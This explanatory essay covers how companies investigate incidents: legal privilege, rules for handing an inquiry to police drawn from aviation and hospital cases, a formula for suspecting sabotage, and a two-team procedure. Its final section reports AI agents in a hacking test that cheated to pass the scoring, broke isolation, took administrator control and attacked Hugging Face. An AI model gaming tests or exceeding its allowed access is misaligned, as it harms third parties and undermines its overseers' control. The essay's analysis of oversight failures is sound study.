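In 1976, accountants found that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug company, had made payments to government officials to win business. Upjohn's chief lawyer sent a questionnaire to managers abroad, and he and outside lawyers interviewed them and some 33 other officers and employees. After the company disclosed some of the payments to the authorities, the tax authority demanded the questionnaires and interview notes. A lower court ruled that attorney-client privilege covered only lawyers' communications with the senior people who would act on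 their advice. The Supreme Court rejected that limit because junior staff often know the facts that a company's lawyers need.

Privilege covers what employees tell the lawyer, but not the underlying facts. Upjohn had given the tax investigators a list of everyone it interviewed, so they could question the same people themselves. Litigants still confuse facts with communications. McGuireWoods' *Upjohn’s Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025) describes a former Colorado deputy sheriff who relied on the distinction to ask for the notes of a lawyer who had investigated her complaint. In the 3 a.m. case, a user's lawyer could ask the engineer under oath why they changed the prompt, but could not normally ask what the engineer had told the company's lawyer.

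The attorney-client privilege covering an internal interview belongs to the company, so its lawyers usually begin by warning employees that they represent only the company. Americans call this an Upjohn warning. The company can waive the privilege without asking the employee, and it has a strong incentive to do so if prosecutors are more lenient with companies that cooperate. An engineer who hears "this is confidential" from a friendly lawyer might easily think it protects them, when it mainly protects the company from outsiders.

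### The Capital One ruling

A related rule, work-product protection, covers documents a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. A company can easily fail to qualify for it, as the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia showed in 2020 in *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*.

Capital One, an American bank, had used the security firm Mandiant since 2015 and renewed its agreement for help with any incident in January 2019. That July, the bank confirmed a data breach and hired the law firm Debevoise. The bank, Debevoise and Mandiant signed a new agreement for the same kinds of work, but Mandiant would now take instructions from the lawyers and deliver its report to them. Customers began to sue on 30 July, according to the law firm Willkie (2020), and later demanded the report.

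A magistrate judge ordered Capital One to hand over Mandiant's report, and a district judge upheld the order in June 2020. Both accepted that the bank had expected lawsuits. But the bank also had to show that Mandiant would have written a substantially different report if lawsuits had been unlikely, and it could not, because its old and new agreements with Mandiant were nearly identical. The bank had first paid Mandiant from a budget for "business critical" expenses. The report had also gone to about 50 employees, the board, four regulators and an accountant, which suggested that the bank needed it for ordinary business. However, the magistrate refused to order the release of materials related to the report, according to JD Supra's *Magistrate Judge Finds Data Breach Investigation Report Not Privileged*.

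Capital One complained that the decision would push companies to hire unfamiliar investigators after every breach. The judge replied that companies could use separate teams, contracts or firms for legal and business purposes.

The ruling is awkward for supporters of blameless postmortems, because the features that make a postmortem useful for learning also make it hard to withhold from people who sue. Engineers write it for an ordinary business purpose, fill it with technical causes and recommendations, and circulate it as widely as they can.

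### What lawyers do to breach investigations

Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, studied how companies respond to this risk. Between 2020 and 2022 they held 69 interviews of 30 to 60 minutes with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. They did not record the interviews, because early discussions had shown that recording would make people uncomfortable or deter them from taking part. At least two of the three researchers attended each interview, and one took notes. They later sent every participant a summary and asked for corrections.

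None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged a written final report, and about half normally told the security firm not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in less than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups". Several lawyers blamed the Capital One ruling for this reluctance. One had asked for written reports in about 75% of cases before the ruling, but went without them in at least 75% of cases afterwards.

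When there was a report, lawyers had usually helped to word it. One told investigators to use "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator remembered arguing for two or three days with lawyers who did not want the report to call a server vulnerable. The lawyer who banned adjectives would also listen to nine suggestions for improvement, then ask the security firm to leave them out of the report. The lawyer's concern was that the client might adopt only three and then suffer a breach that one of the others would have prevented.

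Engineers often did not get the information they needed. Lawyers confined important discussions to a small group of decision-makers, and technical staff sometimes had to leave a call once they had answered the lawyers' questions. Many lawyers thought it was enough to pass on recommendations orally. Investigators compared this to a game of telephone, and one pointed out that a list of 7,000 network addresses to block can't be passed on that way. Several lawyers were least willing to commission a report when a company's security had been very poor.

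Schwarcz and colleagues warn that interviews cannot establish how common a practice is or what causes it. They mostly approached specialists in breach response and did not interview companies' in-house lawyers. The investigators they interviewed had a commercial reason to resent lawyers, who now controlled much of their work. But the lawyers described most of these practices themselves, often without embarrassment, which makes the main findings fairly convincing. The study concerns cyberattacks in general. Lawyers may be just as cautious when the suspect is an employee and the failure is in an AI model, but the study did not test this.

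The researchers propose a privilege that would protect a company's response to a breach, whether or not a lawyer directed it. In exchange, the company would have to publish standard information about what happened. They oppose extending the privilege to security work done before a breach, because that could hide a company's failure to take basic precautions. The arrangement is also attractive for AI incidents, because engineers could write frankly about the faulty review step while injured users and regulators would still get the basic facts. But it would need legislation, and it would protect the company's documents without giving the engineer any immunity.

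### If the engineer confesses

Suppose the company in the 3 a.m. case promises the engineer in writing that nothing they say in the interview will lead to discipline. The engineer then admits that they caused the harmful answers on purpose, to embarrass a manager who had refused them a promotion. The log fits a hurried repair just as well as it fits this story, so the confession is the only good evidence of intent.

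The company can deal with the immediate danger without breaking its promise. It can ask what else the engineer changed, check their other work and remove their access to live systems. HSSIB's exception for serious and continuing risks rests on much the same reasoning. Losing access may feel like a punishment to the engineer, so the company should have mentioned the possibility when it made the promise. Deciding whether to dismiss them is harder.

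The main reason to keep the promise is that the company learned about the sabotage, and got a chance to look for more, only because the engineer believed it. If it now dismisses them, colleagues will hear that a written promise is worthless and may not come forward later, even though most of them would be reporting honest mistakes. Fairness is another reason, since the engineer gave up the chance to stay silent or hire a lawyer in return for the promise. The company wrote the terms and could have excluded sabotage. Depending on the country and the contract, the engineer might also have grounds to challenge the dismissal in court.

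The users who received harmful answers, however, never agreed to forgive anyone. Honest colleagues may be more alarmed by working beside a known saboteur than by losing a protection they never expected to need. As Reason points out, morale suffers because people resent seeing dangerous conduct go unpunished. A saboteur who expects to be discovered could also exploit an unconditional promise by asking for an interview and confessing everything, so that the company could no longer dismiss them. NASA's rules prevent this by excluding deliberate acts and crimes.

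The engineer's protection depends largely on whether the company promised not to use the engineer's words or not to punish the act at all. Under the first promise, it could still dismiss the engineer on other evidence, such as a message announcing the plan to a friend the day before. It would need to show that it hadn't found the message only because of the confession. American prosecutors face a similar burden when they compel a witness to testify and guarantee not to use the testimony against them. Since *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), they have had to prove that their evidence against the witness came from an independent source. A company can prepare to meet its burden by copying the records before the interview and writing down which ones it already plans to search.

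If no such evidence turns up, the company should probably keep its word about discipline, move the engineer to work where they can do no damage, and perhaps negotiate a paid departure. This will annoy almost everyone, but it does less harm than losing the trust of several hundred other engineers. The answer would be different if somebody had died, because the promise would then protect the company from an embarrassing dismissal as much as it protected the engineer, and few outsiders would accept it as a reason to do nothing. In any case, a promise about discipline does not commit the company to conceal a crime, and the company will normally have to comply with a prosecutor's subpoena.

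The managers are badly placed to make this decision because they are angry and the company may be facing lawsuits over the harmful answers. In England, the High Court may admit an HSSIB report only if the interests of justice outweigh the risks of deterring future witnesses and harming efforts to make care safer. A company could adopt that test and have an outside arbitrator, named before the incident, make the decision.

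Next time, the company could also write a better promise. It could excuse mistakes and well-meant shortcuts but not intentional harm, and tell staff this before the interview begins. The company would lose few confessions, since most saboteurs presumably do not confess anyway. The bigger problem would be for an engineer who broke the review rule with good intentions. They would have to admit that they acted on purpose, then hope that the company believed their reasons.

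## Handover rules: when a safety inquiry becomes a criminal or disciplinary one

A company that excuses mistakes but not intentional harm may not know which it is dealing with until partway through an inquiry. It therefore needs a handover trigger, a stated condition for switching from an investigation meant to learn from the incident to one that treats someone as a suspect. Aviation authorities have used such triggers for decades. English hospitals are due to get one in 2027, after a public inquiry into the case of a nurse whose murder convictions are again under review.

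### The rules after an air crash

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) normally leads. Its investigations of most transport accidents have priority over those of any other federal agency (49 U.S.C. 1131, govinfo). Other agencies may take part, but not in deciding the probable cause. The board's own regulation also gives it the first right of access to the wreckage (FindLaw).

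In November 2000, Congress added two provisions about crime. If a federal law enforcement agency suspects an intentional criminal act and notifies the board, the board stays in charge but must work with the agency to preserve the evidence. If the Attorney General, after consulting the board's chair, determines that circumstances "reasonably indicate" that an "intentional criminal act" may have caused the accident, the board "shall relinquish investigative priority to the Federal Bureau of Investigation".

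The Attorney General can act without proof, or even a belief that a crime is more likely than not. This low bar is easier to accept because the board loses only its priority and may continue its own investigation. The agencies must exchange "appropriate information" in good time, but the statute does not define that phrase, so somebody still has to decide whether a mechanic's admission qualifies.

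Annex 13, the international standard, has a simpler rule. If investigators know or suspect that an accident involved unlawful interference, such as hijacking or sabotage, they must make sure the country's aviation security authorities are told immediately. Training slides from ICAO, the UN agency for civil aviation, say that investigators "don't need to be absolutely sure" and that the interference need not have caused the accident. The rule requires only this notification and leaves each country to decide who then leads the investigation.

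EU Regulation 996/2010 also requires the chief investigator to alert the authorities as soon as suspicion arises. The investigator must share relevant information with them, subject to the regulation's protections for witness statements and cockpit recordings, and may continue the safety investigation. Each member state must also make "advance arrangements" between its safety investigators and other authorities, such as prosecutors. These must cover access to the crash site, the preservation of evidence, progress briefings, the exchange and proper use of information, and the resolution of conflicts. The two sides can thus agree before an accident on who gets to examine a flight recorder.

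### EgyptAir 990 and Germanwings 9525

On 31 October 1999, an EgyptAir Boeing 767 flying from New York to Cairo dived into the Atlantic, killing all 217 people aboard. Egypt asked the US National Transportation Safety Board to lead the investigation. The recorders indicated that the relief first officer, alone in the cockpit, had disconnected the autopilot and pushed the nose down while repeating an Arabic phrase meaning "I rely on God". About two weeks after the crash, the board was preparing to hand the case to the FBI. Egyptian officials objected that the phrase was an everyday prayer and asked for time to have their own experts hear the recording, and the handover never took place.

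In 2002 the board attributed the crash to the relief first officer's control inputs and said it had not determined why he made them. Egypt's aviation authority blamed a possible mechanical fault in the elevator controls.

The American handover provisions became law a year and a day after this crash. Under them, the recordings would probably have been enough for the Attorney General to put the FBI in charge. It is hard to say whether that would have been better. The FBI might have learned more about the pilot's motive, but nobody was alive to prosecute, and Egypt had already taken even the plan to hand over the inquiry as an accusation. An engineer's colleagues may react the same way when the security team takes over an inquiry, even if the company says it is keeping an open mind.

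Suspicion of a crime can also turn out to be wrong. When a TWA jumbo jet exploded off Long Island in 1996, the FBI spent 16 months looking for a bomb or a missile and found no evidence of a crime. The safety board, which had kept working throughout, traced the explosion to fuel vapour in a tank, probably ignited by a short circuit. If the board had waited for the FBI to finish, its work on fuel tanks would have started more than a year late.

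Germanwings flight 9525 hit a mountain in the French Alps on 24 March 2015, killing 150 people. Searchers found the cockpit voice recorder the same day. Two days later, a French prosecutor announced that the co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, had locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately flown the aircraft into the ground. The evidence was unusually clear and French prosecutors had already opened an inquiry, so nobody lost time arguing about what should trigger a handover to them.

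The French safety investigators continued for another year and found things that the prosecutor had less reason to look for, since the culprit was dead. Lubitz had seen several doctors about his mental health, and two weeks before the crash one of them had recommended treatment in a psychiatric hospital. None of the doctors told the aviation authorities. The investigators thought that Lubitz had probably hidden his illness partly because he feared losing his licence and his income, and that the doctors lacked clear rules on when to break confidentiality. The prosecutor's finding concerned only Lubitz, but airlines and regulators could act on both of these findings.

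The European rules protected the recording less well. Before the prosecutor had spoken, newspapers reported that one pilot had been unable to get back into the cockpit, and pilots' associations protested about the leak. Pilots accept a microphone in the cockpit on the understanding that it serves safety. A leak of an engineer's interview at an AI company could make colleagues reluctant to be interviewed.

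### The Letby case

The case of Lucy Letby, a neonatal nurse at the Countess of Chester Hospital in England, needs more caution because her guilt is disputed. She is serving 15 whole-life terms for murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others in 2015 and 2016. She maintains her innocence, and courts twice refused her permission to appeal in 2024, according to Hits Radio's *Lucy Letby*.

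The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which can refer possible miscarriages of justice to an appeal court, is reviewing Lucy Letby's convictions. In July 2026 it directed London's Metropolitan Police to look into one aspect of the original investigation. Officers are understood to be examining an email from a key prosecution witness that differs from his trial evidence, according to Hits Radio's *‘One specific aspect’ of Lucy Letby convictions being looked at*. In November her lawyers asked for an urgent review, citing concerns about a prosecution expert and alleged failures to disclose evidence, according to IBTimes UK's *Lucy Letby Convictions Face Review Call After Expert Witness Disclosure Concerns* (2026). As of early December 2026, the convictions stand.

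Senior doctors at the hospital raised the possibility of deliberate harm early on. Managers moved Letby to office work in July 2016 but did not call the police until the following spring. In the meantime, they treated the deaths mainly as a problem with the service and asked the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health to review the unit.

Lady Justice Thirlwall's public inquiry reported on the hospital's conduct in September 2026. It found that managers should have called the police much earlier and that earlier action would have saved some babies, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Government response to the Thirlwall Inquiry* (2026). The judge also thought the Royal College should have seen at once that this was a matter for the police. Lowden (2026), in *Thirlwall Inquiry*, lists the health service's "no blame" culture among the wider failings the judge identified.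 But Thirlwall did not examine Letby's guilt, which was outside her role, and her finding that some babies would have been saved depends on the convictions.

If the convictions are sound, reviewing the deaths as a service problem delayed catching a murderer. Reviewers who ask about staffing levels and equipment will find shortcomings in almost any hospital unit, and may stop there.

In February 2025 a panel of 14 specialists, led by the Canadian neonatologist Shoo Lee, concluded that natural causes or poor treatment explained all the deaths and injuries it had examined. If the panel is right, the convictions are unsound, and the police and the courts mistook a struggling unit's failings for one nurse's crimes. A similar mistake happened in the Netherlands, where a court convicted the nurse Lucia de Berk of seven murders in 2004. Another court acquitted her in 2010, after experts had found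 that the deaths could well have been natural.

The hospital's managers chose between a police investigation and a medical review when they could have had both. They could not have known in 2016 which account was true. Under either one, they needed to keep the nurse away from patients, let the police investigate, and have independent doctors examine the quality of care whether or not the police found a suspect.

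Thirlwall's remedy is a one-page "Suspicion of Deliberate Harm Protocol", which she wants the health service to distribute by 31 March 2027. According to the Thirlwall Inquiry's *Chapter 45*, managers must act immediately on any suspicion raised in good faith, even if they don't believe it or the person raising it is unsure. They may do nothing only if the concern is obviously irrational or malicious, and they must record that judgement. One of the first steps is likely to be moving the suspected person to protect patients. Hospital staff's employment contracts would require them to follow the protocol.

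This leaves managers very little discretion, and the managers at the Countess of Chester had used theirs badly. *The strange omission in the Thirwall inquiry report* (Ham, 2026) recounts that the inquiry criticised the hospital's top executives for obstructing a police investigation and acting to protect the hospital's reputation. The protocol will also take many innocent nurses away from patients for a few weeks, since colleagues can be sincere but mistaken. That is a heavy burden for those nurses, but small compared with a baby's death. Few chatbot failures have stakes this high, so an AI company would need a higher threshold for most incidents.

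| Rule | Trigger | Who decides | Effect on the safety inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| US law, first step | Suspicion of an intentional crime | A federal law enforcement agency | Stays in charge; must preserve evidence |
| US law, second step | Circumstances "reasonably indicate" that such a crime may be the cause | Attorney General, after consulting the board's chair | Loses priority; may continue |
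| Annex 13 | Known or suspected unlawful interference | Safety investigators | Continues; each country decides who leads |
| EU Regulation 996/2010 | Known or suspected unlawful interference | Chief safety investigator | May continue, under advance arrangements |
| Thirlwall's proposed protocol | A suspicion raised in good faith | Hospital managers, with almost no discretion | Not the protocol's main subject |

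### Safety and security at nuclear plants

Nuclear operators face the conflict every day. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compared safety culture with security culture in its 2008 guidance on nuclear security culture, and its safety advisers did so again in a 2010 report. Both cultures need staff who question what they see, follow procedures and report weaknesses. But safety staff want to share reports widely, because another plant may have the same faulty valve, while security staff want to restrict them to people who need to know, because a description of a weak point is also useful to an attacker.

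Physical protection causes similar trouble. A barrier that slows down intruders can also slow down firefighters, or operators who need to reach equipment in an emergency. In the Germanwings crash, the captain was locked out by a reinforced cockpit door of the kind regulators had required after the hijackings of September 2001. The IAEA's advisers want plants to plan safety and security together and to check whether each new measure for one harms the other.

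The operator of Belgium's Doel nuclear plant had to apply both approaches in August 2014, after somebody opened a valve and drained about 65,000 litres of lubricating oil from a turbine. The damage kept the reactor shut for more than four months. The operator soon concluded that it was sabotage, but the police never identified the culprit. The operator added cameras and made staff enter sensitive areas in pairs. Pairing staff, like requiring a second approval for prompt edits, works whatever the person's motive, but it does not settle whom to question after an incident or how strong the suspicion must be before questioning them.

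### How much suspicion is enough

A simple calculation gives a starting point. Let *p* be the probability of malice, *C* the cost of wrongly suspecting an innocent person, and *L* the cost of missing a saboteur. If the company opens a suspect investigation, it is making a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. If it does not, the expected cost is *pL*. Suspicion is therefore justified when

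*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If missing a saboteur is twenty times as bad as suspecting an innocent person, the threshold for suspicion is a 1/21 probability of sabotage, or about 4.8%. Under the invented rates used earlier for changes that bypassed review, the missing approval alone (0.5%) is well below this threshold, and missing logs (23%) are well above it. The missing approval alone would justify suspicion only if the company thought missing a saboteur was at least 199 times as bad as wrongly suspecting an engineer.

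The threshold depends on what the company is considering, because *C* varies with the action. If quietly copying an engineer's records does a tenth as much harm as accusing them and prevents the same loss, the threshold falls to about 0.5%, so a missing approval would be barely enough reason to do it. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If *C* for dismissal is accordingly ten times *L*, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. A company can thus consistently investigate someone at 5% and refuse to dismiss them at 80%. The two steps in the American statute follow the same logic, since a change of leadership requires more than the suspicion that is enough for preserving evidence.

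### What the formula leaves out

The most important omission is the reports that a company loses later. Suppose staff hear about a wrongful investigation and keep ten problems to themselves, and each report would have been worth 0.3*C*. The total harm from the mistake is then 4*C* instead of *C*, and the threshold rises from 4.8% to 16.7%. If they keep thirty problems to themselves, it rises to 33%, and even missing logs would no longer justify treating the engineer as a suspect. These numbers are guesses, and a company can't count reports that nobody made. But managers who ignore the effect will set the threshold too low.

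The formula also assumes that a suspect investigation always catches the saboteur. One that is less likely to succeed needs stronger grounds. If it succeeds only half the time, it saves only half of *L* on average, and the threshold rises from 4.8% to 9.1%.

A very large *L* leads to absurd results. In a company where 5 of 5,000 employees are malicious, the probability that a random employee is malicious is 0.1%. If a missed saboteur does more than 999 times as much harm as a wrongful suspicion, the company should treat its entire staff as suspects, permanently. Some people at AI companies believe that a stolen or sabotaged model could kill thousands, so they could easily arrive at such a ratio. The mistake is to hold *C* fixed as suspicion spreads, because a company that suspects everyone will hear very little from anyone, including the colleague who has noticed something odd about the real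 saboteur. The company would do better to lower *L* with controls that don't require accusing anyone, such as a second approval for every change.

The people who estimate *C* are usually not the ones who bear it. A wrongful investigation means an awkward month for an executive, but it may end the accused engineer's career, and an employee on a work visa may also lose the right to stay in the country. Someone other than the executive should therefore estimate *C* before any incident occurs.

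### A procedure with two teams

An AI company could combine these rules by starting with a learning investigation unless the event can hardly be accidental, as with the hidden recorder at OpenAI. Most failures are innocent, and a learning investigation gets to the engineer sooner.

The trigger should be a short written list of observable signs. It might include logs that are missing without a known technical reason, an explanation that other records contradict, an alarm disabled shortly before the change, or a colleague's serious concern about deliberate harm. The list should not include a missing approval or a manager's feeling that the engineer seems evasive. One sign would lead the company to preserve more evidence and perhaps restrict the engineer's access. Stronger signs, or several together, would lead to a handover.

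A board member or an outside lawyer could decide on the handover, provided the company names them in advance, along with a deputy who can be reached at night. Neither team should decide alone, since each is likely to see an incident as the kind it handles. The engineer's manager is also a poor choice, as is any executive who would be embarrassed by one of the possible decisions. Whoever decides should write down their reasons, including any for not handing the case over, as Thirlwall wants hospital managers to do.

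The learning team and the investigative team need different members and separate files. After a handover, the learning team stops interviewing the suspect but continues repairing the system, as the safety board could after handing the lead to the FBI.

Only factual information about the engineer passes between the teams, and only from the learning team to the security team. The learning team hands over logs, test results and copies of files, but not anything the engineer said, for the same reasons that testimony is protected in the first place. The security team does not share its suspicions with the learning team, but it must report any technical weakness it finds to the people who can fix it.

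The line between a fact and a statement is not always clear. If the engineer says, "Look at the test server, I tried it there first", the server's log is a fact, but the learning team knows about it from a statement. Most such cases can be settled by checking the list of planned searches that the security team wrote before the interview. Anything that emerges only in the interview stays with the learning team, unless it reveals a continuing danger or the engineer agrees to share it, as an innocent engineer often will.

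### The 3 a.m. edit, hour by hour

The following timeline applies this procedure to the hypothetical prompt change. It is an illustration, and the details are invented.

The colleague on night duty restores the old prompt at 4:10, and by 5:00 has copied the logs and required a second approval for all prompt edits.

At 8:00, the managers see the engineer's name in the log and call the outside lawyer who decides on handovers. Her only evidence is a missing approval, so she opens a learning investigation. The security team lists the records it would search if it had to.

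**9:30.** An investigator from the learning team tells the engineer that the company excuses mistakes and well-meant shortcuts but not intentional harm, and that the notes stay with the learning team. The engineer says that users had complained about the chatbot refusing harmless questions, that no reviewer was on duty, and that the new prompt had worked well on the test server.

**11:00.** The engineers who maintain the prompt tool confirm that anyone can skip the review step by ticking a box, and they remove the box. The learning team circulates a timeline of what the system did, leaving out the engineer's account for now.

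**13:00.** The security team discovers that the test server's log for that night is missing, which is one of the signs on the trigger list. The logging system's operators say that a clean-up program wrongly deletes about one log in twenty. With the invented rates from earlier, the probability of malice is about 6%. That is above the simple threshold of 4.8% but well below the 16.7% threshold that allows for lost reports. The lawyer decides against a handover. She asks the engineer to work without access to live systems until the evening, explaining that this is a precaution and not a finding. She also asks for a backup of the log.

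Because the two teams work separately, the security team does not know that the missing log could confirm the engineer's story, and the learning team does not know that the log is missing. If the engineer agrees to share what they said about the test server, both teams can see why the backup matters.

The backup arrives at 16:00. If it shows that the engineer tried the new prompt for forty minutes and got sensible answers, the lawyer records that the inquiry remains a learning investigation and restores the engineer's access. The postmortem can then cover the night rota and why the tests missed the problem.

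If the backup shows instead that the engineer kept rewriting the prompt until the chatbot gave harmful answers, and then published that version, the safety investigator hands the case to the security team. This is not quite proof, since people also provoke harmful answers to learn how to prevent them. The security team tells the engineer that they are under suspicion and may want their own lawyer, then interviews them from the beginning and checks everything else they have changed. The review step is already fixed in either case.

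### Companies too small for two teams

A company with twenty employees cannot staff two investigation teams and a neutral decision-maker, but the three roles need only separate people, not separate departments. An engineer from another project can lead the learning investigation. A security firm or law firm can handle any investigation of a suspect under a contract signed in advance, and an outside director can decide which kind of investigation is needed.

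A company would rarely need the outside firm. At the same invented rates, about 13 of every 1,000 changes that bypass review also have missing logs, so a company with 20 such changes a year would call the firm for this reason about once every four years. It would pay mainly for keeping the firm available and for the day or two it takes to agree on the terms.

At a company this small, everyone will still guess who is under suspicion, and the founder may be the person who skipped the review. Only somebody with power over the founder, such as an investor on the board, can do much about the second problem. The companies that train the most capable models have less excuse, since they employ thousands of people and already pay for security teams.

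Small countries have the same difficulty with air crashes, because few can keep a full team of investigators on standby. Annex 13 allows a country to delegate all or part of an investigation to another country, as Egypt did after the crash of EgyptAir Flight 990. Small AI companies could similarly agree to lend each other investigators, although they would first have to trust a competitor with their logs.

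## Incidents in which the AI model acted and staff missed the signs

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other AI developers. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. An agent is a model that carries out long tasks by itself, running commands and using software tools. These agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability.

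The agents were mostly trying to pass the test. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. Agents assigned one of these programs looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents shared ideas on a message board they had improvised inside one of OpenAI's software tools, and around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

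Nothing published suggests that any employee wanted this to happen. But staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks, so an inquiry has to explain why they let the tests continue.

### What staff saw between May and July

OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, many of them without internet access. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and other agents accessing the internet without permission around 26 May. The report does not mention whom, if anyone, the team told.

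On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic knocked out the tool that contained the message board. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the tool. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weak points they had found. But the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the message board existed or understand what the communication between agents meant. The tests resumed on 7 July, and between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face.

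Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a worried customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. After another alarm on 19 July, OpenAI's investigators found within about a day that models in the company's own test were responsible. They stopped the test and told Hugging Face, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July. By 23 July it had shut down the family of research models mainly responsible, except for one copy that it found six days later.

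OpenAI's responders knew about the message board on 27 June, more than a week before the tests resumed, but the information had not reached the leaders who needed it in early July. Better detection would not have fixed this failure of process.

### The June decision and the substitution test

The advice of 27 June may pass the substitution test, even though it looks terrible now, because comparable responders with the same information might well have given it too. A test of hacking ability is likely to set off hacking alarms, and the responders had reason to think the test environment was sealed. The agents had taken administrator control of the tool the evening before, but nobody discovered this until 5 July. OpenAI also seems to have had no agreed list of model behaviours that required staff to stop a test, since it is only now drawing one up.

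However, the responders had worked out that supposedly isolated agents were communicating and moving through the network. This was more than a noisy test, and a cautious colleague might have paused the run while asking someone who understood the models.

The on-call staff probably pass the test, but two missing facts could change that. If they knew what another team had seen in May, the June alarm was at least their second sign of the same problem, which makes their advice harder to excuse. If they could only advise, and someone in research had the final say, the test should apply to that person as well.

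OpenAI could settle some of this by giving ten on-call engineers from other companies the alarm and the responders' notes, without telling them what happened next, and counting how many would have stopped the run. The engineers would need to have not followed the news, and finding them may be the hardest part.

Even a clear pass on the substitution test would excuse only the responders. In a letter to OpenAI, US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cites a staffer who told Time magazine that related incidents "have been happening for a while" inside the company. If that is true, the on-call staff may have grown used to misbehaving agents, much as hospitals have grown used to doctors who skip hand hygiene. As a bad habit becomes more common, each person passes the test more easily and managers bear more of the responsibility.

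Executives may have had a more direct warning. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times summary of emails in which two employees told top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to proceed as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. Whether this was reckless in David Marx's sense depends on how specific the emails were, since executives at a large company presumably receive many warnings about things that never happen. Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, wants the management replaced, but the published excerpts give little support for that.

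Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, think talk of "rogue agents" hides such decisions. They describe 64 days of operational failures, from the first sighting in May to the shutdown of the last copy in July, and warn that investigators who start from the model's behaviour may build the company's defence. They are right that somebody chose to resume the tests on 7 July. That decision deserves at least as much scrutiny as the one in June, because by then staff had found an administrator-level break-in. But Nguyen and colleagues write that OpenAI "ignored" the signs in May, which goes beyond the published evidence. The team may have reported the signs to somebody who failed to pass them on.

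### How OpenAI investigated itself

OpenAI's report resembles a blameless postmortem. The company identifies staff only by function, as "an internal team" or "on-call response staff", and admits that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Leaving out names was sensible, because the public could otherwise have come to associate the whole incident with the engineer on duty that Saturday in June.

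The report lacks the detailed first-hand accounts that engineers give in Etsy's postmortems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that it contains no employee's reasoning. Readers learn that the on-call staff thought the run could continue, but not why. An engineer facing a similar alarm at another company would find that explanation more useful than most of the technical detail.

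Lawyers may be part of the reason. OpenAI describes its outside counsel as a key partner in the response, and the outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, were there to assist counsel. Companies often choose this arrangement to obtain legal privilege. Still, OpenAI published more than 30 pages, far more than most of the lawyers Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed would have liked. The company was also still reviewing its handling of such incidents when the report came out, so it may know more about its employees' reasoning than it has published.

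The promised changes address the June decision more directly. When monitoring software detects something worrying, it should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. For the most severe alarms, staff are paged at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This would reverse what was apparently the default in June, when the run continued unless responders had a reason to stop it. OpenAI is also defining which behaviours require escalation, which teams must take part, and who may pause a test or approve its restart.

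OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but staff received an alarm on 27 June and decided to carry on. The new rule about pausing will probably help more than the new alarms, provided research leaders accept losing time to false alarms.

### Six days on site

OpenAI also invited in three outside investigators, two from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for their analysis.

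The agreement covered seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. It excluded OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. The nine conversations were about the agents' behaviour and the data, and none of the seven questions covered why staff had missed the warnings. OpenAI's report is therefore still the main public account of the June decision, and the outside investigators did not check it.

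*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) calls these limits "terrifying". Blumenthal asked why OpenAI had supplied data for only a limited period. He pointed out that other researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Those researchers think OpenAI knew about the site by June. If they are right, the period OpenAI chose left out some of the most important evidence about what its staff knew.

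There is still a reasonable case for the inquiry's limits. OpenAI did not have to let anyone in, and it twice invited the investigators back with more data after they pointed out gaps. Three people could not have judged the whole company in six days. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, calls the inquiry an excellent precedent in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. A narrow report within weeks also gives other companies something to act on while the longer arguments continue.

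METR also acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of its drafting and editing choices, though it stands by its conclusions. METR was in effect treating OpenAI as a just culture treats an employee who comes forward. Such leniency usually encourages disclosure, but leaves outsiders unable to tell how much was lost through it.

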